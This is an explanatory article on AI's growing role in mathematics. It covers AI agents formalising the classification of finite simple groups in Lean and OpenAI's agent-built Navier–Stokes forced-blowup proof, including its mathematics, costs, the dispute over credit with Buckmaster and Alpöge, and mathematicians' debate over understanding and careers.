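Gómez-Serrano expected concrete, quantitative fields to benefit first. He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that computers cope better with numbers than with "abstract concepts like groups", but that nobody knew where the boundary would end up. That boundary has since moved quickly. A proof checker can accept or reject any argument written in a formal language, so a system that writes formal proofs does not need a numerical score. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works this way, and SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026) reports that it solved nine of 353 problems posed by Paul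 Erdős. This is under 3%, but Frieder's objection does not apply to the result. Groups were Gómez-Serrano's example of a difficult concept, but by October 2026 AI agents had also formalised the longest proof in group theory.

### Who checks the proofs?

In August 2026, Brown University reported Gómez-Serrano's view that people still have to check AI output rigorously. His fellow panellists at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum had questioned this a year earlier. In *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, Harris (2025) reports that Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton computer scientist who works on automated proof, expected proof assistants to replace human checkers soon. Arora also guessed that AI would be good at making conjectures, which he called "the creative part".

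Yang-Hui He, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, was more cautious about conjectures. To pass the "Birch test", which he devised with colleagues, an AI must, without human influence, produce a conjecture that people can interpret and find interesting enough to work on. He told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that nothing in the hundreds of papers from the past decade had passed. The cubes would probably fail too, since people posed the question and spotted the pattern. But he could imagine AI doing all of mathematics one day, with mathematicians as "priests to oracles" who comment on its proofs. Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa replied that AI will remove people from the process only if they choose to let it.

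Later events support Arora's view on checking. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days. Lean checked every step, which no person could have done. Most of the errors found in the human-written proof were minor, but 34 problems were serious enough to need resolving.

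The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification relies on. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, dates the faulty argument to 1986, so the error had gone uncorrected for 40 years. According to the article, Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon repaired the gap together, using a new theorem.

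People still had plenty to do. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and say that the agents started from a blueprint. The agents also had a proof to follow, so the project is much better evidence about checking mathematics than about discovering it. Lean cannot check whether the code defines a simple group as mathematicians do, so someone has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are a tiny fraction of the 43.1 million lines. Gómez-Serrano's rule therefore needs narrowing. People must make sure that the computer has proved the right statement, but they no longer have to verify every step themselves.

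### Understanding and careers

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems, and that AI could speed up real understanding. They object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Solving such a problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies are announcing solutions too fast for this to happen, and without properly crediting earlier work.

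Gómez-Serrano also wants intuition from AI's results, but he is much more optimistic. He told Brown University that there are "many opportunities out there for whoever can manage to understand these tools". In the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica interview, he advised young mathematicians to stay informed and keep an open mind. "We're starting from scratch in many ways," he said, which he saw as a chance to lead in deciding how people will do mathematics.

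The medallists worry about how those young people will learn. Supervisors often choose a student's problem for the skills it will develop, and the student won't develop them if an AI produces the answer. The AlphaEvolve study gives this worry some support, because experts got much better results from the system than other users did, and they had acquired their expertise without it. Gómez-Serrano, who shares the concern about skills, warned in Heidelberg that without careful thought "we will not really know how to react", as Musser reports.

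More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign and published his reasons. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He points out that no individual could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, even though people wrote all of it. Interpreting an AI's proof, he says, may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". That is a fair reply to anyone who expects one person to understand every proof, but it does not answer the medallists' question of who will train those mathematicians or pay for them.

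The Heidelberg panel also disagreed about that. Gómez-Serrano did not take a position on hiring. Arora compared mathematics to chess, which is more popular than ever even though machines have long played it better than people. Fraser was certain that AI would affect jobs, and doubted that the public would keep supporting mathematicians once they were "cut out of the loop".

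## How far and how fast: his forecasts and the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof

Gómez-Serrano took no position on jobs in Heidelberg, but he has been willing to say how fast he expects mathematics to move. His forecasts come from three interviews:

- June 2025: He told El País that he expected a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within five years. He counted three serious rival groups and called AI his own team's advantage. He would not say whether AI would match the best mathematicians within five or ten years.
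- Mid-2025: He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that results which then took a year or two would take a few days.
- August 2026: According to Brown University, he did not expect a definitive answer on Navier–Stokes overnight, and proving a candidate could take years. Both statements are the writer's paraphrases.

The August remarks were about his own search with physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which had so far covered only simpler equations in one or two dimensions. The full three-dimensional problem is much more complex, and he joked that "there are far easier ways to make a million dollars." OpenAI's agents had a proof ten days after Brown published the profile.

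### What OpenAI did

OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September 2026. Semafor's date, 28 August, is when the company began training the model. OpenAI had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and decided to try its new internal model on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents at once, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups of agents had to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others to find a blowup.

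OpenAI also set easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished its proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

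Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison estimated $15 million, but he priced all 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) that the agents wrote, at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, which would cost $6.5 million at that rate, so the two estimates are compatible.

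### Why the prize problem allows a force

OpenAI's proof concerns the forced equations, in which an external force acts on the fluid. Fefferman's official description of the prize problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B hold that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI proved statements C and D, which hold that some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force lead to a breakdown.

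A and C could both be true, because A concerns only fluids without a force. Somebody may still prove that those fluids stay smooth forever.

It may seem that a force makes blowup easy. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. But the force has to stay smooth even at the moment of blowup. A much simpler equation shows the difficulty:

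du/dt = u² + f

Here u is a single number that changes with time. If u = 2/(1−t), the left side is 2/(1−t)² and u² is 4/(1−t)², so f must be −2/(1−t)². That force becomes infinite at t = 1, which the problem doesn't allow. But if u = 1/(1−t) + (1−t)², the infinite parts cancel and leave f = −4(1−t) − (1−t)⁴, which is smooth. OpenAI's agents had to find this kind of cancellation for a whole fluid, where the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all become enormous near the blowup.

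### The layered construction

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on forced blowups for years. Their approach goes back to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. It uses no computers, whereas most of their colleagues relied on simulations with guaranteed error bounds. Córdoba likes to joke that he doesn't use AI because he has Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

They build the flow from infinitely many layers, none of which has a singularity. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* explains that the earlier layers amplify the finer ripples of the later ones. If the first layer takes half a second to do this, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many layers can act within one second, and their sum can then blow up.

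Each layer needs only a small, smooth force, but the total may not be smooth. Suppose the force on layer n has size 1/8ⁿ and its ripples are 4ⁿ times finer than the original ones. Each derivative multiplies the size by roughly 4ⁿ. The slopes then have sizes of about 1/2ⁿ and add up to something finite, but the second derivatives grow like 2ⁿ. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved an Euler blowup whose force was about this smooth, with a well-behaved slope but no guaranteed second derivative. With their colleague Zheng, they extended the method to fluids with friction much weaker than ordinary viscosity. To win the prize, they still needed a smooth force and full viscosity.

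OpenAI's fluid starts at rest. The force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards. The vortex shrinks in every direction, but faster in width than in length, so it becomes more and more elongated, "like spaghetti". Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, set out its proportions. At time τ before the blowup, the vortex has a radius of about τ^(1/2) and a length of about τ^(1/2−h), where h is positive but less than 1/100. The average speeds around and along the axis are at most about τ^(−1/2−h). The energy of this core is roughly its volume times the square of the speed:

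τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

The exponent is positive, so the core's energy falls towards zero while its speed becomes infinite. The shape changes extremely slowly. As τ falls from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the ratio of length to width grows less than tenfold.

Across the vortex, viscosity remains as strong as the steepening, because τ divided by the square of the radius stays constant. Unlike the DeepMind plan, the proof therefore doesn't depend on finding an Euler profile for which viscosity hardly matters. It fits Vicol's expectation that a Navier–Stokes blowup would come from an interplay between viscosity and flow.

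The vortex alone satisfies the equations only approximately, and the error becomes infinite at the blowup. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* how the proof removes this error by adding short bursts of fine ripples. A ripple such as sin(kx) averages to zero, so it hardly changes the overall velocity. But its square averages to 1/2, and the fluid equations multiply the velocity by itself, so the ripples still push on the flow. The proof shapes them so that this push cancels the infinite part of the error, and further corrections leave only a smooth force.

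In the earlier construction, the ripples carried the growth from layer to layer, whereas here the vortex supplies the growth and the ripples correct the error. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have borrowed mainly the strategy of designing a flow and its force together from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That is still a large contribution, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two mathematicians are the heroes of the story.

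### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Gómez-Serrano on imploding gases and on the first PINN searches, also took up the forcing approach. He collaborated with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Scientific American, they began about a year before the announcement and made slow progress until 15 August 2026, when they obtained an Euler blowup with a smooth force. They had a Lean-verified proof a week later. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

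The two made their work public just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than planned, because OpenAI had heard about it. They had proved blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler, Boussinesq and porous-media equations. They also believed they had a proof for Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but Lean had not yet verified it. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster objects that OpenAI started only after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, and that its result used an approach almost nobody else was exploring. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models for their unpublished work. In his statement, he appears to suggest that the company's researchers or agents may have benefited from this use, though he says he does not know whether they did.

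OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair's forced Euler result came first and says it offered them a joint announcement. It adds that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and that its own Euler result is for a fluid with no external force.

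The agents could have found the forced route without any private drafts. The official problem lists statements C and D, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers, and the agents could search a copy of the internet. But the drafts may still have played a part, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that researchers may therefore no longer trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. The Royal Spanish Mathematical Society expressed "urgent concern" about the lack of transparency, according to Europa Press' *Matemáticos avisan de la "falta de transparencia" de OpenAI* (2026).

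Martínez-Zoroa has been milder. Plagiarism "would be a very strong word", he said in Europa Press' *Luis Martínez Zoroa, clave en la resolución de uno de los Problemas* (2026). But the headline of Fernández de Lis's *A year of work by two Spanish mathematicians versus 88 hours* (2026) quotes the Spanish side as saying "Without our idea, AI wouldn't have solved it". Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The Clay Institute will consider whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

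### How the forecasts turned out

The solution came 15 months after Gómez-Serrano predicted one within five years. His forecast was correct, but his remarks in August suggest he did not expect an answer so soon.

He judged the competition less well. OpenAI began work on the problem only in September 2026, so it can hardly have been one of the three rivals he had in mind in June 2025. He was right that AI would be an advantage, but his team had spent years adapting small networks to particular equations, and the advantage went to other people using language models. These were available to anyone who could pay for them, including Buckmaster. No PINN played any reported part in OpenAI's proof.

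OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on a problem that had been open for about 90 years, which goes well beyond Gómez-Serrano's claim about results that take a year or two. But the 88 hours don't include the five years since Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation, and if all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. Gómez-Serrano had in mind mathematicians working with new tools, so Buckmaster and Alpöge's project is a better test of his claim. They gained a lot of speed, but the whole project still took much longer than days, with most of a year of slow work before their breakthrough in August.

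He had also declined to say whether AI would match the best mathematicians within five or ten years. That now looks too cautious about AI's ability to prove a precisely stated theorem. The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence about whether AI can invent a new approach, since people had already supplied the strategy.

The largest gap seems to be between the years he allowed for proving a candidate and the 17 hours OpenAI needed for Lean, but these are different tasks. The agents had already written an argument, and GPT-6 Astra translated it into a form whose every step Lean could check. A PINN produces only numbers, so mathematicians still have to find and write the argument that turns them into a theorem before Lean can check it.

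The 88 hours are a somewhat better comparison, because the agents produced their argument in that time. But they were free to design a flow that suited a proof, whereas someone with a PINN candidate has to build a proof around that particular candidate. Gómez-Serrano's forecast also depended on his networks finding a Navier–Stokes candidate, and no such candidate has been reported. So nobody has tested the forecast directly, though language-model agents might well shorten the work of proving a PINN candidate too.

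Gómez-Serrano appears not to have commented publicly on OpenAI's proof since 8 September, apart from general remarks on AI-assisted proof in the abstract of his Harvard lecture on 11 September.

### Did mathematicians learn much from the proof?

Tao and the other medallists regard solving a famous problem as a proxy for the real goal, understanding. By that standard, many specialists found OpenAI's proof disappointing. Howlett's Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the force as a loophole in the question. Most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the proof answers the Clay Institute's question, but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved".

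The criticism gained support on 17 September, when Constantin and two colleagues posted a proof that OpenAI's blowup cannot occur without its force. They use the growth rates of the construction's average flow and the perfect symmetry of its core around its axis. They suppose the force is analytic, meaning that its values in any small region determine it everywhere nearby. The velocity must then be analytic too, so the symmetry of the core extends to the surrounding fluid. They prove that a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays smooth, so it cannot blow up. A force of zero is analytic, so the force cannot vanish near the singular point.

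Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method will never solve the full problem, "barring some completely new idea". But the theorem covers only constructions with both features, and leaves open an unforced blowup with a less symmetric core or different growth rates. Nobody appears to have settled the unforced case by early December 2026.

Córdoba defends the use of a force on physical grounds, since "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force". That is true, but OpenAI's force is artificial because it has to fit the vortex and its ripples exactly. Uniform gravity, a natural force, only changes the pressure in a fluid of constant density, so it cannot help to cause a blowup. Gómez-Serrano told Brown University that he wanted to know whether the equations "fully explain the world" or are only approximations. A blowup that needs such an artificial force is weaker evidence on that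 question than an unforced one would be.

Mathematicians have nevertheless quickly learned something from the proof. The three authors took nine days to identify which features of the blowup make a force unavoidable. They also found that the part of the flow that breaks the symmetry has to become increasingly rough near the singularity, so the ripples are essential to the blowup. By November Lei and Ren had completed a two-part account of the whole argument, which they describe as "readable and accessible" and for which they claim no original mathematics. The medallists feared that this kind of digestion would stop. It took about two months for this proof, which agents had written in under four days.
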